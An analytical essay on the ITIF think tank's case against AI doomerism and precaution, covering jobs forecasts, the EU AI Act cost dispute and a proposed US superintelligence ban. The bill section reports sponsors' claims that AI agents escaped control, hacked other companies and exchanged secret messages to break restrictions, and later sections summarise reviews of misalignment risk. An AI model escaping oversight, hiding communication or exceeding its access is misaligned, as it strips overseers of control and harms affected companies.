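# The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and its campaign against AI doomerism and precaution

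## ITIF, its leaders and its case against the precautionary principle

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF) is a nonprofit think tank in Washington that studies technology policy and presses governments to speed up innovation. On artificial intelligence, it disputes the warnings of "AI doomers", a critical label for people who think AI could cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, many of whom reject the term. It also opposes the precautionary principle, the rule that a technology's proponents must prove it safe before the public may widely use it. The two disputes are connected because people who expect a catastrophe have good reason to want proof of safety first, which will seem like nothing but delay to those who think the catastrophe is imaginary.

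The economist Robert Atkinson founded ITIF in 2006. He had been vice president of the Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank close to centrist Democrats, where he directed the Technology and New Economy Project, according to the US Economic Development Administration's profile *Robert Atkinson*. Daniel Castro joined ITIF in 2007 and later founded its data and AI policy arm, the Center for Data Innovation, which has staff in Washington, Brussels and London and issues reports under its own name. Castro succeeded Atkinson as president on 4 May 2026. ITIF said the board chose him unanimously.

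ITIF's pages differ on whether Castro still directs the Center. In its handover announcement, ITIF described the directorship as a post he had held previously. But his current ITIF biography, *Daniel Castro*, which lists work up to November 2026, says he "is director", and the Center for Data Innovation's *About the Center* also names him as its head. He probably holds both posts.

In the year to February 2025 ITIF took in $5.8 million, including $5.25 million in contributions, and spent $6.9 million, according to the tax-filing data in Civic Intelligence's *Information Technology and Innovation*. ITIF's *Our Supporters* lists about sixty donors that gave more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, without amounts. Five are foundations, and nearly all the rest are companies and trade associations, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Former US Representatives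 Philip English, a Republican, and Ron Kind, a Democrat, co-chair the board; ITIF (2023) announced Kind's appointment. The treasurer, Jason Oxman, has also headed the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association for technology companies. ITIF paid the council $132,000 in the year to February 2025 for personnel services and shared space.

Critics say that ITIF speaks for large technology companies. The Next Web's *Big tech tries to derail EU AI policy* (2021) made the charge after the Center estimated that the EU's planned AI law would cost Europe €31 billion. The article named eight board members who worked, or had worked, in government affairs or public policy for companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Facebook. Four of the eight still appear as directors in the filing for the year to February 2025, which does not give their employers. ITIF answers in general terms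 in its statement of principles, where it claims editorial independence under an internal code of ethics and openly professes "a considered faith in markets and businesses of all sizes".

On AI, the donor list is weaker evidence for the charge that ITIF is a mouthpiece for its donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on companies to "pace the frontier", and Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Alphabet's Google DeepMind have also supported slower development. All three companies are on the donor list, directly or through a parent. Castro still argued against a slowdown in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026). But a think tank can contradict a donor's chief executive and share the donors' general interest in light regulation, so the funding is a reason to check ITIF's arguments closely, not to reject them unchecked.

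### Two principles

Castro and Michael McLaughlin set out the core of the case in ITIF's *Ten Ways the Precautionary Principle Undermines Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They define the precautionary principle as a rule about the burden of proof. If an innovation may harm the public or the environment, governments should limit its use until the people proposing it show that it will not cause harm.

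Their alternative, the innovation principle, is that governments should encourage new technology by default. They presume that most innovations benefit society and carry modest, reversible risks, and that market pressure, liability law and existing regulation can usually deal with any problems. They support a new rule only where those forces can reasonably be expected to fall short and the potential harm is more than minor. Even then, they want lawmakers to design the rule to hinder innovation as little as possible and to aim penalties at people who cause harm. Castro and McLaughlin say it is legitimate, for example, to regulate autonomous vehicles for safety, but they object to limiting the vehicles to save jobs.

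They sort the policies they oppose into three classes, with eleven examples. The harshest policies are bans. In 2017 the Upstate Transportation Association, a taxi industry group, urged New York to ban self-driving cars for 50 years. The next harshest require prior approval, which they call "Mother may I?" regulation. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, for example, proposed a National Algorithms Safety Board that would review major algorithms before companies used them. The mildest policies allow the technology but attach costly requirements. A 2008 Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before they capture a customer's fingerprint or face scan, and Nest, which makes smart doorbells, does not offer its face-recognition feature there.

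Of these examples, only prior approval shifts the burden of proof as the definition describes. The taxi lobby feared that self-driving cars would work, and was not asking anyone to prove them safe. The Illinois law requires consent regardless of any evidence of safety. Castro and McLaughlin stretch "precautionary" to cover most rules they consider excessive, which makes the principle look more widespread and sillier than it is.

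ITIF's first objection to Shneiderman's board is that existing regulators can already do the job. Its example is the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees a device that uses AI to look for diabetic eye disease. But the agency reviews new devices of that kind before they go on sale, and the manufacturer has to supply the evidence. For a product that could hurt a patient, ITIF thus accepts without comment the burden of proof that the precautionary principle imposes.

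### What precaution costs

The best part of the 2019 report is its point that when a government blocks a technology, people lose its benefits, and nobody tells them what they missed. Castro and McLaughlin's main example is genetically modified crops. Several countries banned growing or importing them over safety fears, despite what the two describe as a virtually unanimous scientific consensus that the crops are safe. Conventional crops yield less, so food costs more, and farmers clear forest to compensate, which adds to greenhouse gas emissions. Research that ITIF cites suggests that the crops could have saved thousands of people who died of malnourishment in African countries that delayed approval. Small African farmers had no vote in Europe, but European bans held down their incomes.

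They expect the same of AI. EU data protection law, for example, gives people the right not to be subject to significant decisions that a machine makes alone. Castro and McLaughlin argue against this right by citing a test in which 20 lawyers and an AI system from LawGeex each looked for risks in five non-disclosure agreements. The lawyers took 92 minutes on average and scored 85 percent, while the system took 26 seconds and scored 94 percent. Most of the time saved is lost if a person must review such work. Requirements also burden small firms more than large ones, because startups have less money to spend on proving that their systems are safe.

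This shows that precaution can be expensive, but not how often it is a mistake. The historical examples are of little help with that question, because Castro and McLaughlin picked cases in which they think the fear was overdone. One New Jersey town banned pedestrians from using the Sony Walkman while crossing the street, and privacy campaigners warned that radio chips would turn passports into "terrorist beacons". An estimate of how often precaution errs would also have to count cases such as asbestos, where the danger was real. The list also includes early calls to ban the automobile, although cars did turn out to be dangerous, and Castro and McLaughlin themselves describe the horse and buggy as "safer" elsewhere in the report. Most people think cars are worth the danger, but that is a judgment about the size of the benefit and doesn't show that the early worriers imagined the harm.

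Gilad Rosner of the IoT Privacy Forum and Vian Bakir of Bangor University object to the way such arguments are framed. In a white paper summarised in Emotional AI's *Hostile Discourse in AI Governing Philosophies*, they complain that some policymakers equate precaution about technology with Luddism, and so offer the public a false choice between innovation and regulation. As a counterexample, they cite the EU's draft AI law, which banned a few uses, such as systems that exploit vulnerable groups in harmful ways, but for many others only required transparency or encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

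They criticize "permissionless innovation", a doctrine that treats government regulation as the enemy. That doesn't quite describe ITIF, which wants public money for research and rejects the romantic view of limited government. The complaint about rhetoric is fair, though. ITIF used to give an annual Luddite Award, and Castro and McLaughlin write that the world is dividing into a camp that supports AI and a camp that opposes it. But many people who want some AI systems tested before release use other AI systems all day. None of this criticism affects ITIF's point about costs.

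### The nuclear exception

Castro and McLaughlin concede that the precautionary principle makes sense for some technologies, such as nuclear power, "because the risk of getting it wrong can be catastrophic". ITIF therefore can't object to precaution as such. The dispute over AI is about whether it belongs with the many technologies whose failures a society can absorb or with the few that include nuclear reactors.

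A simple illustration, with invented numbers, shows why the class matters so much. Suppose a technology brings a benefit B if it proves harmless and a harm H if it proves dangerous, and let p be the probability that it is dangerous. On average, allowing it pays when

p × H < (1 − p) × B

Suppose B is 100 and p is 1 percent. The right-hand side is then 0.99 × 100, or 99, so allowing the technology is worthwhile only if 0.01 × H is below 99, or H is below 9,900. A program that recommends films might do harm of 50 at worst, and a government that demanded proof of its safety would waste its benefits. If a reactor's failure would do harm of 50,000, the expected loss is 500 and the expected gain is 99, so the government should refuse to allow it, even though it is 99 percent likely to be fine.

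So one rule leads to both ITIF's verdict on most technologies and its verdict on nuclear power. The limit on H also changes quickly with p. It falls to 900 when p is 10 percent and rises to 99,900 when p is 0.1 percent. For a harm of one million to stay within the limit, p would have to be below about one in ten thousand. That is a problem for everybody, because no one knows how to measure the probability of an unprecedented event that precisely.

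ITIF advises letting a technology spread and writing targeted rules for specific problems if they occur. Such rules can reduce the expected harm. If regulators notice the harm in time with probability d, and can then prevent or repair a share r of it, the average harm left over is (1 − d × r) × H. With the earlier harm of 50,000 and both d and r at 90 percent, 9,500 remains. This is just under the limit of 9,900, so a technology that looked too dangerous to allow is now worth allowing. If d falls to 50 percent and r stays at 90 percent, 27,500 remains, which is far over the limit.

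The two factors multiply, so one cannot substitute for the other. A lender's biased credit model does well on both because rejected applicants complain, and the lender can change the model and compensate them. Asbestos did badly on the first because the diseases it causes appear decades after exposure, and by then the material was in millions of buildings. Human extinction scores zero on the second. The innovation principle relies heavily on liability law, which has the same limits because it requires a surviving plaintiff and a defendant who can pay.

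In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the Lancaster University economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) adds a third option to the government's choice between allowing and blocking an innovation. Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding how strong noisy evidence must be before acting on it when the two possible mistakes do different amounts of harm. Here the mistakes are blocking an innovation that society should have had and allowing one that it should not. A red light is best if wrongly blocking does little harm compared with wrongly allowing, and a green light is best if it does much more. In between, Kaivanto recommends an amber light, which means waiting and monitoring. Kaivanto's example is the regulatory sandbox, where firms test a system for a limited time and on a limited scale, and both they and the regulator learn which mistake would be more harmful.

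On this account the two principles are compatible in their weak forms, which require weighing both kinds of error fully. ITIF's innovation principle, with its case-by-case approach, is fairly close to a weak form. The precautionary principle as ITIF defines it is a strong one, because it bars wide use of a technology until someone has proved it safe. Much of the conflict in the 2019 report comes from that mismatch. When Castro and McLaughlin discuss a policy they like, they too favour proceeding with caution. California at first required a driver behind the wheel of every autonomous car under test, and in 2018, as the technology improved, it allowed tests without one. They call rules of this sort "more logical" than New York's, which made companies test under police supervision and pay for the escort.

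Basing policy on this distinction requires deciding which class advanced AI belongs to, and ITIF's reasons for its answer have changed. In 2019 Castro and McLaughlin dismissed Musk's warnings of catastrophe as "nonsense". They quoted the AI researcher Pedro Domingos, who said there was no chance of a machine takeover. If the probability is zero, no harm is large enough to matter, and AI belongs in the same class as films and doorbells.

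By September 2026 Castro's argument was more careful. Writing for the Center for Data Innovation, he argued that estimates of the probability of extinction have no empirical basis, because no AI system has ever caused an extinction and no method exists for forecasting one from present capabilities. For it to happen, he wrote, AI would have to become far more capable, acquire aims that conflict with human interests, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection, and then overcome every remaining obstacle. Castro grants that researchers have shown some of these steps in controlled settings, but he sees little evidence that the whole sequence will happen.

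The length of the chain is a good argument for a low p, but the missing track record is a much weaker one. Governments had no record of commercial meltdowns when they licensed the first commercial reactors, and ITIF still thinks precaution was right for nuclear power. If p is unknown, whether AI counts as under the limit depends on the presumption one started with. Castro concludes that the uncertainty is a reason for research, and proposes tests for dangerous capabilities, better containment and closer monitoring. In the illustration, these measures could lower p or raise d, but they cannot raise r where the harm is extinction. They would therefore have to work before the first failure, and advocates of a slowdown doubt that they will be ready by then.

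## ITIF's answer to warnings of catastrophe and mass unemployment

A decade ago, ITIF was much ruder about warnings of catastrophe. In December 2015, ITIF (2015) put "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse on the shortlist for its annual Luddite Award, a prize for the year's worst anti-technology ideas. The nine other nominees included campaigners for a ban on "killer robots", states that limited automatic licence-plate readers, and Wyoming, for outlawing citizen science. The "alarmists" won a public online poll with 27 percent of the vote, and in January 2016 ITIF gave the award to a loose group of scientists and public figures, including Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking.

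Atkinson's reason, as quoted by ITIF, was that doomsday scenarios frighten policymakers and the public, and that this is likely to erode support for research and adoption. He did not think either man was personally a Luddite, and he granted that hardly anyone invested as much in AI research as Musk.

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, had already replied to the nomination. Russell and Tegmark (2015), in *Think-tank dismisses leading AI researchers as luddites*, pointed out that thousands of AI researchers had endorsed the agenda ITIF was mocking. They wanted research on keeping AI beneficial, not less AI, and compared themselves to the biologists and chemists who supported bans on biological and chemical weapons without harming their own fields. ITIF had declared that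 superhuman AI was "a long, long way off" and that this should not be debatable. Russell and Tegmark replied that ITIF gave no argument for this claim, and that AI researchers' estimates in surveys ranged from fairly soon to never. They added that if the hardest safety questions take decades to answer, research should start early even when the danger is distant.

Atkinson was wrong that warnings about AI would deprive the field of funding. Russell and Tegmark could already point to record investment in AI during two years of loud warnings, and the field has not lacked money since. Amodei is one of the best-known people issuing such warnings, yet Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, reported that Anthropic was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue. Atkinson was more accurate in expecting the worry to lead to calls to slow research. Russell and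 Tegmark wrote that their movement did not aim to slow AI research, but in March 2023 Tegmark's institute published an open letter asking for a six-month pause, and Musk signed it.

In June 2016, *"It's Going to Kill Us!" and Other Myths About the Future* (Atkinson, 2016) argued against the fear of extinction, treating it as the last of five myths. Atkinson argued that people overestimated the pace of progress, because computer chips were improving more slowly and AI had advanced only modestly outside deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data. He also thought machines and minds were such different systems that even major advances were unlikely to produce human-level imagination or adaptability. For the time being, he wrote, we would be lucky to get a machine smart enough to make us a sandwich. If machines with human-level abilities were ever built, he argued, people would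 keep control of them, because "we would never build them unless they are largely safe".

Atkinson's argument about pace has held up worst. Deep learning, which he set aside as the exception, turned out to be enough, and it underlies all of today's leading models. The difference between machines and minds matters less than he thought, since a system can be dangerously good at hacking without resembling a human mind. His argument about control is still worth debating. Companies have strong reasons not to build something that would ruin them, but his argument assumes that they can tell in advance whether a system is safe and that none will take a risk to get ahead of a rival.

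The same report called for more public research on making AI "safer, more secure, and more transparent". Russell and Tegmark said that six months earlier, ITIF had called such research unnecessary.

### The tech panic cycle

By 2023 ChatGPT had made the sandwich joke look dated, and ITIF's Center for Data Innovation focused more on how people react to machines. In *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution*, Grady and Castro (2023) argued that fear of a new technology follows a predictable "tech panic cycle" with four stages. In the first, Trusting Beginnings, few people outside the field know the technology and fear is low. In Rising Panic, activists, threatened industries, politicians and journalists amplify one another's claims up to a "height of hysteria". In Deflating Fears, the public uses the technology and sees that much of the predicted harm hasn't happened.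 By Moving On, people take the technology for granted and the alarmists have turned to newer ones.

Recorded sound is one of ITIF's three main historical cases, along with printed books and films. Edison invented the phonograph in 1877, and a year later the New York Times suggested dealing with him with "a hemp rope". Early recordings were poor and posed little threat to live musicians, but they improved, and some artists began to live entirely off records. The composer John Philip Sousa warned that singing would no longer be a fine accomplishment. In 1930 the American Federation of Musicians, a union, unsuccessfully asked federal regulators to limit the playing of records on the radio. Newspapers blamed jazz for suicides and murders, and a Heidelberg physician blamed the jazz age for tooth decay.

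By 1942 records filled 55.9 percent of music airtime on American radio. The union banned its members from making more, and 73 percent of Americans in one poll wanted legal action against it. After a Senate committee hearing, the union agreed to wind down the ban in return for royalties. Grady and Castro say the Moving On stage began with that deal, and note that live music in the United States now earns far more than it did in the 1970s.

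ITIF's papers are strongest on how quickly people forget old panics. Newspapers once claimed that bicycles drove people insane, yet the technology critic Tristan Harris said that bicycles, unlike social media, had upset nobody. People who think that this time is different should know that many others have thought so before.

As a guide to policy, though, the model has the same flaw as the historical examples in ITIF's 2019 report. Grady and Castro built it from fears that faded, so it describes how fears fade. Lawmakers need to tell a sound alarm from a false one while the argument is still going on, and the four stages don't give them a way to do so, because a sound alarm also attracts excited journalists and industries with something to lose. Grady and Castro concede that many past concerns were legitimate, and that some harms did not occur because society and markets adapted.

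The musicians are an example of that adaptation. Their union wanted a share of the profits from recordings and stopped work until it got one. Grady and Castro themselves consider Sousa's complaint about composers' rights legitimate. The fear of records subsided partly because people acted on it, which is awkward for the report's advice that lawmakers hold off on new laws aimed at generative AI until the last stage.

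That stage can also take a long time to arrive. Recorded sound took about 65 years to reach it, and printed books took centuries. Familiarity with AI does not seem to be calming people much. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites a survey in which 46 percent of US adults used language models at work by mid-2025, yet a year later a senator was proposing to ban the most advanced systems outright. Grady and Castro could answer that the height of hysteria is still to come, but if the peak can come at any time, lawmakers can't use the cycle to judge how long to wait.

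### Jobs

ITIF's case is stronger on unemployment, because people have predicted it many times and economists can check what happened. Atkinson and his colleague John Wu used US census data on occupations from 1850 to 2015 and judged which job gains and losses technology had caused. Car repair grew after Ford's Model T, for example, and household service shrank after the washing machine. According to Futurism, they concluded that automation eliminated fewer jobs between 2010 and 2015 than in any other period they studied, and admitted that deciding what technology had caused was "clearly a judgement call and subject to errors".

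Atkinson (2023) told a US Senate forum that the average worker produces about seven times as much per hour as in 1900, while unemployment is no higher. When a machine lets a firm produce the same output with fewer people, he said, prices fall or wages and profits rise. People spend the savings or extra income, and the businesses where they spend it hire more staff. Atkinson also checked a 2013 forecast by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, which put 47 percent of US jobs at risk. By his account, they ranked insurance underwriters as the most endangered occupation, but the number of underwriters grew 16.4 percent by the end of 2021. He conceded that language models might affect routine knowledge work more than ITIF's earlier analysis had allowed for.

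Amodei has warned since May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within one to five years. Reason's *Anthropic's CEO Says AI Needs More Regulation* (2025) quoted Atkinson's answer that losing half of those jobs over five years would equal "only about six weeks of normal labor-market churn".

The sum behind this appears in ITIF's *Will AI Really Eliminate Entry-Level Jobs?* (2026). Entry-level white-collar jobs account for just under 15 percent of the US labour force, so losing half of them over five years means losing about 2.6 million a year. In a normal year, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that ITIF cites, employers lay off or fire about 20 million people. The annual loss in weeks of ordinary layoffs is then

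2.6 ÷ 20 × 52 ≈ 6.8

The annual loss equals nearly seven weeks of layoffs, and it recurs in each of the five years, for a total of 13 million jobs, or about 34 weeks of layoffs. Atkinson's quoted remark and ITIF's own summary of it both compare the five-year loss to six weeks of layoffs, which makes it look less than a fifth of its actual size.

Churn is also a poor measure of Amodei's concern, which is jobs that disappear. The 20 million include people whose employer filled the same post a week later, and many of the others soon find work elsewhere, so a year of heavy churn can end with more jobs than it began with. Net job growth is a better comparison. Atkinson's Senate statement puts it at 16 million from 2013 to 2023, or about 1.6 million a year. A loss of 2.6 million a year would cancel all of that growth and eliminate another million jobs.

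ITIF's figures can reproduce Amodei's forecast. Thirteen million people are about 7.5 percent of the labour force, and ITIF puts current unemployment at about 4 percent. If none of the 13 million found other work, unemployment would rise to about 11.5 percent, within Amodei's range. If half did, it would be a little under 8 percent, and if all did, it would stay at 4 percent. Atkinson and Amodei could therefore agree on how many jobs AI will eliminate and still disagree about unemployment, because unemployment also depends on how many people find new jobs. By counting the losses as ordinary churn, Atkinson assumes that nearly everyone who loses a job will find another.

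ITIF gives two reasons to expect this. The first is that jobless graduates would still spend money from their families, savings or the government, and so create demand for workers. This argument is weak because a parent who supports a graduate has less to spend on other things, and the graduate would have spent more with a salary. The second is Atkinson's argument about productivity, which has historical support. But it holds only if the extra spending goes to work that people still do better or more cheaply than machines. ITIF's examples are plumbers, patrol officers, health aides and the adult on board a self-driving school bus.

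The range of such work is shrinking, at least for desk work. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. The best agent at the time scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. A freelance project is much better defined than a job, with a clear brief and a definite end, so the score is not a forecast of layoffs. But Atkinson's 2016 case that AI would struggle to replace workers relied on nearly all AI being "narrow", built to do one thing well, and that is no longer true.

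Employment has so far behaved more as Atkinson expected. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, saw no material rise in US unemployment from AI. In *What is really happening to jobs*, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research judged the effect on total employment likely small, though it thought AI might be partly to blame for a hard market for new graduates. Around the middle of the year, Axios described the job market as fairly healthy overall but bad for many white-collar professionals. ITIF was also right to correct Senator Mark Warner, who had put unemployment among recent graduates at 9 percent; the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's figure for December 2025 was 5.6 percent.

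The most worrying evidence concerns young workers. Using records from ADP, the largest US payroll company, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 16 percent relative to less exposed work. The absolute fall was 6 percent from late 2022 to September 2025, according to Reason. Iscenko and Millet (2026) challenged the finding, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that other critics blamed interest rates, earlier overhiring by technology companies and remote work. If AI is the cause, job losses have begun where Amodei predicted, but on a far smaller scale.

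None of this settles a forecast that runs to 2030. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market is still in the first inning* calls findings from current data "necessarily weak signals about the future". The same caution applies to ITIF's favourite chart, from *An AI Job Apocalypse* (2025), which shows a 30-year decline in quarterly job losses as a share of employment. As ITIF acknowledges, the data stop in 2024, before the supposed apocalypse began. ITIF has also celebrated winning a ten-year bet that unemployment would be below 7.5 percent in June 2025, one month after Amodei made his prediction.

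### The bill to ban superintelligence

On 3 September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called Sanders the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability at most or all cognitive tasks. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had set rules and a review process. People who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

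The same month, ITIF issued a statement in which Castro called the ban "a profound mistake". He wrote that people can already see AI's benefits, whereas "many of the most dire risks remain speculative". He wants developers and the government to keep working on safety and security as AI becomes more capable, and Congress to strengthen that work. He added that China would not stop if the United States did, so a ban would give Beijing an advantage and leave the underlying risks in place.

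Castro describes the bill as a ban on "advances in artificial intelligence", and its definition of superintelligence supports that description. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, includes any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A system that only equals people would be illegal, and a prosecutor could make a case against some that already exist. Castro's point about China is less complete. A ban in one country would leave the risk from others, but the sponsors also want international agreements and export controls to stop superintelligence everywhere. Castro could reasonably doubt that China would sign or comply, but his statement doesn't mention that part of the plan.

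Since 2016, ITIF has mainly changed what it says about the machines. Atkinson thought they would never be capable enough to threaten anyone, whereas Castro wants more capable ones for medicine and science and accepts that they raise "real questions". Its policy has hardly changed. In 2016 ITIF already wanted faster development alongside safety research and preferred to deal with risks as they arose.

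Castro no longer treats every danger as hypothetical, either. In April 2026, *Federal Government Should Partner With Frontier AI Labs on Cybersecurity Defense* (Kertai and Castro, 2026) warned of a growing threat from AI-powered cyberattacks, and in May ITIF (2026) quoted Castro saying "the cyber threat is real". He called the use of AI for defence "the only solution" and opposed new controls on AI systems. The National Academies' *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* agrees that AI could eventually favour defenders, given investment and collaboration, but expects it to favour attackers first. During that period, delaying the release of the most capable models might help a hospital that still has to patch its systems.

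The bill's sponsors say the danger is no longer speculative. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, they write that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all acknowledged cases in which their AI escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. They also describe more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI that got onto the internet, exchanged tens of thousands of secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The sponsors complain that companies have done nothing meaningful to honour their promises to stop if safeguards fail. This is a little unfair to OpenAI. Kahn reported that it paused training for two weeks and added security controls after a hack of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

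These incidents don't show that extinction is likely, and the sponsors' warning that AI-designed viruses could lead to tens of millions of deaths is still speculation. But "speculative" is the wrong word for loss of control, which by the sponsors' account has now happened at three companies. Castro has granted only that researchers have shown some of the steps towards a catastrophe in controlled settings, which doesn't cover hacking another company's systems.

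The delay at OpenAI is also a problem for ITIF's preference for fixing harms as they appear, because someone has to notice them first. Anthropic had a longer lapse. According to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers for chemical and biological weapons risks. In its report, Anthropic also raised its rating of the risk from misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low".

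METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that rating in October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, which supports Castro on the models of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

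Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its analysis that capabilities might change suddenly as models grow. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the danger that AI might speed up its own development. METR again judged the catastrophic risk low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Castro wants capabilities to keep growing while safety work proceeds. If the models are safe mainly because they can't yet do enough damage, the safety work has to catch up before they become able to.

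## The EU AI Act and the disputed €31 billion estimate

ITIF's main dispute with the European Union is over the cost of regulation. The EU AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021 and the EU adopted in 2024, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, such as those that grade students, screen job applicants or score borrowers, must meet requirements on training data, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. Systems such as chatbots only have to meet transparency requirements, and the Act leaves most other uses unregulated. Companies must show that a high-risk system complies before they sell it or anyone uses it. This is the burden of proof that ITIF objects to in the precautionary principle. ITIF predicted that the Act would be the most restrictive AI law in the world and would drive European founders abroad.

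In July 2021, Benjamin Mueller, a senior policy analyst at the Center for Data Innovation, estimated in *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* that the draft act would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. He added in a press release, *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, that a small business with a turnover of €10 million could face costs of up to €400,000 for one high-risk product, or about 40 percent of its profits.

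### How Mueller reached €31 billion

Mueller took his inputs from research that the Commission had paid for. In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) estimated the cost of the planned requirements. The team came from the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, and two consultancies. Their standard case was an AI system that costs €170,000 to develop, and they estimated the yearly cost of each of five requirements. Human oversight, for example, would cost €7,764, while the most expensive requirement, robustness and accuracy, would cost €10,733. All five together would cost €29,277, or about 17 percent of the development cost.

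They also made two forecasts of how much the EU would invest in AI. The higher one totals €182 billion for 2021 to 2025, and 17 percent of that is €31 billion. Mueller had evidently applied the full compliance cost to every euro of AI investment. With the lower forecast, the same method gives less than €14 billion.

The "almost 20 percent" is probably the same 17 percent, counted as a fall in investment. But a higher cost doesn't reduce spending by the same percentage, because some companies will pay it and invest anyway. The two headline figures also conflict. If companies cancelled a fifth of their AI projects, they would owe no compliance costs on those projects, and the €31 billion would fall to about €25 billion.

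### The CEPS rebuttal

The Next Web dismissed the estimate as "fuzzy, cherry-picked math" without saying which step was wrong. CEPS objected in *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (September 2021) that the 17 percent applies only to high-risk systems. The study had assumed that these make up 10 percent of all AI systems, and the Commission expected between 5 and 15 percent. Even for a high-risk system, only a company that did not already meet any of the requirements would pay the full 17 percent.

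A rough sum, which comes from neither side, gives the size of the first error. Mueller's total implies AI investment of

31 ÷ 0.17 ≈ €182 billion

If a tenth of that goes into high-risk systems, the cost of compliance is

182 × 0.10 × 0.17 ≈ €3.1 billion

The result rises and falls with the share of investment that counts as high-risk:

| High-risk share | Who assumed it | Cost over five years |
|---|---|---|
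| 5% | Commission, low end | €1.6 billion |
| 10% | Renda and colleagues | €3.1 billion |
| 15% | Commission, high end | €4.7 billion |
| 35% | Mueller, in reply to critics | €10.9 billion |
| 100% | Mueller, in effect, in the original estimate | €31 billion |

Mueller defended his estimate in an exchange with the Commission that Tech Monitor published. He called the 10 percent figure arbitrary and said that the sectors covered by the high-risk label make up as much as 35 percent of the European economy. But as CEPS pointed out, the Act lists particular uses, not whole sectors. In education, for example, it covers software that assesses students or decides admissions, but not software that plans timetables. Even a 35 percent share would cut the total to about a third of Mueller's estimate.

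The 10 percent isn't well founded either. Renda and colleagues wrote that the true proportion was unknown and would depend on how the law defined high risk. The AI news site ActuIA reported a survey of 113 European start-ups in which nearly 33 percent would class their system as high-risk and another 15 percent were unsure. That result is much closer to Mueller's number than to the study's, although it measures a share of start-ups rather than of investment, and founders may misread the law. CEPS conceded that researchers could reasonably challenge the 10 percent, and that the final Act might cost more or less than the study had estimated.

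The allowance for what companies already do is partly guesswork too. Renda and colleagues ranked industries by how heavily they use data, assumed that the best prepared could avoid half the cost, and let the others catch up over time. These assumptions lower the cost in 2025 by 36 percent. With that discount and 10 percent coverage, their yearly figures add up to €2.4 billion over the five years, or €4.4 billion with certification. They left out outside lawyers' fees, which range from €250 to €1,600 an hour, and the sales a company loses while waiting for a certificate.

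Mueller told Tech Monitor that if companies already do much of what the Act requires, there is less need for the Act. The Commission answered that it could not leave safety and fundamental rights to companies' goodwill. The Commission's argument is stronger, because a rule can cost careful companies little and still restrain careless ones. But neither side put a value on the harm the Act might prevent, so even with a perfect cost estimate, lawmakers could not judge whether the Act was worth its cost.

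### The small firm's €400,000

The €400,000 is for a company that has to set up a quality management system, which consists of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added the highest one-off cost, €330,000, to a yearly €71,400, and complained that the study's own numbers were different. That complaint was unfair, because the sum makes sense as a first-year cost, and Renda and colleagues themselves give €401,450 as the maximum for a firm with 100 employees and no such system.

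Mueller mistakenly applied it to a business with up to 50 employees. For a firm of 50, Renda and colleagues put the first-year cost at €216,000 to €319,000, or €159,000 to €202,000 if the firm only needs to upgrade an existing system. Mueller's 40 percent implies yearly profits of about €1 million, so at the top of the study's range, the firm would lose 32 percent of its profits in the first year and about 7 percent in each later year.

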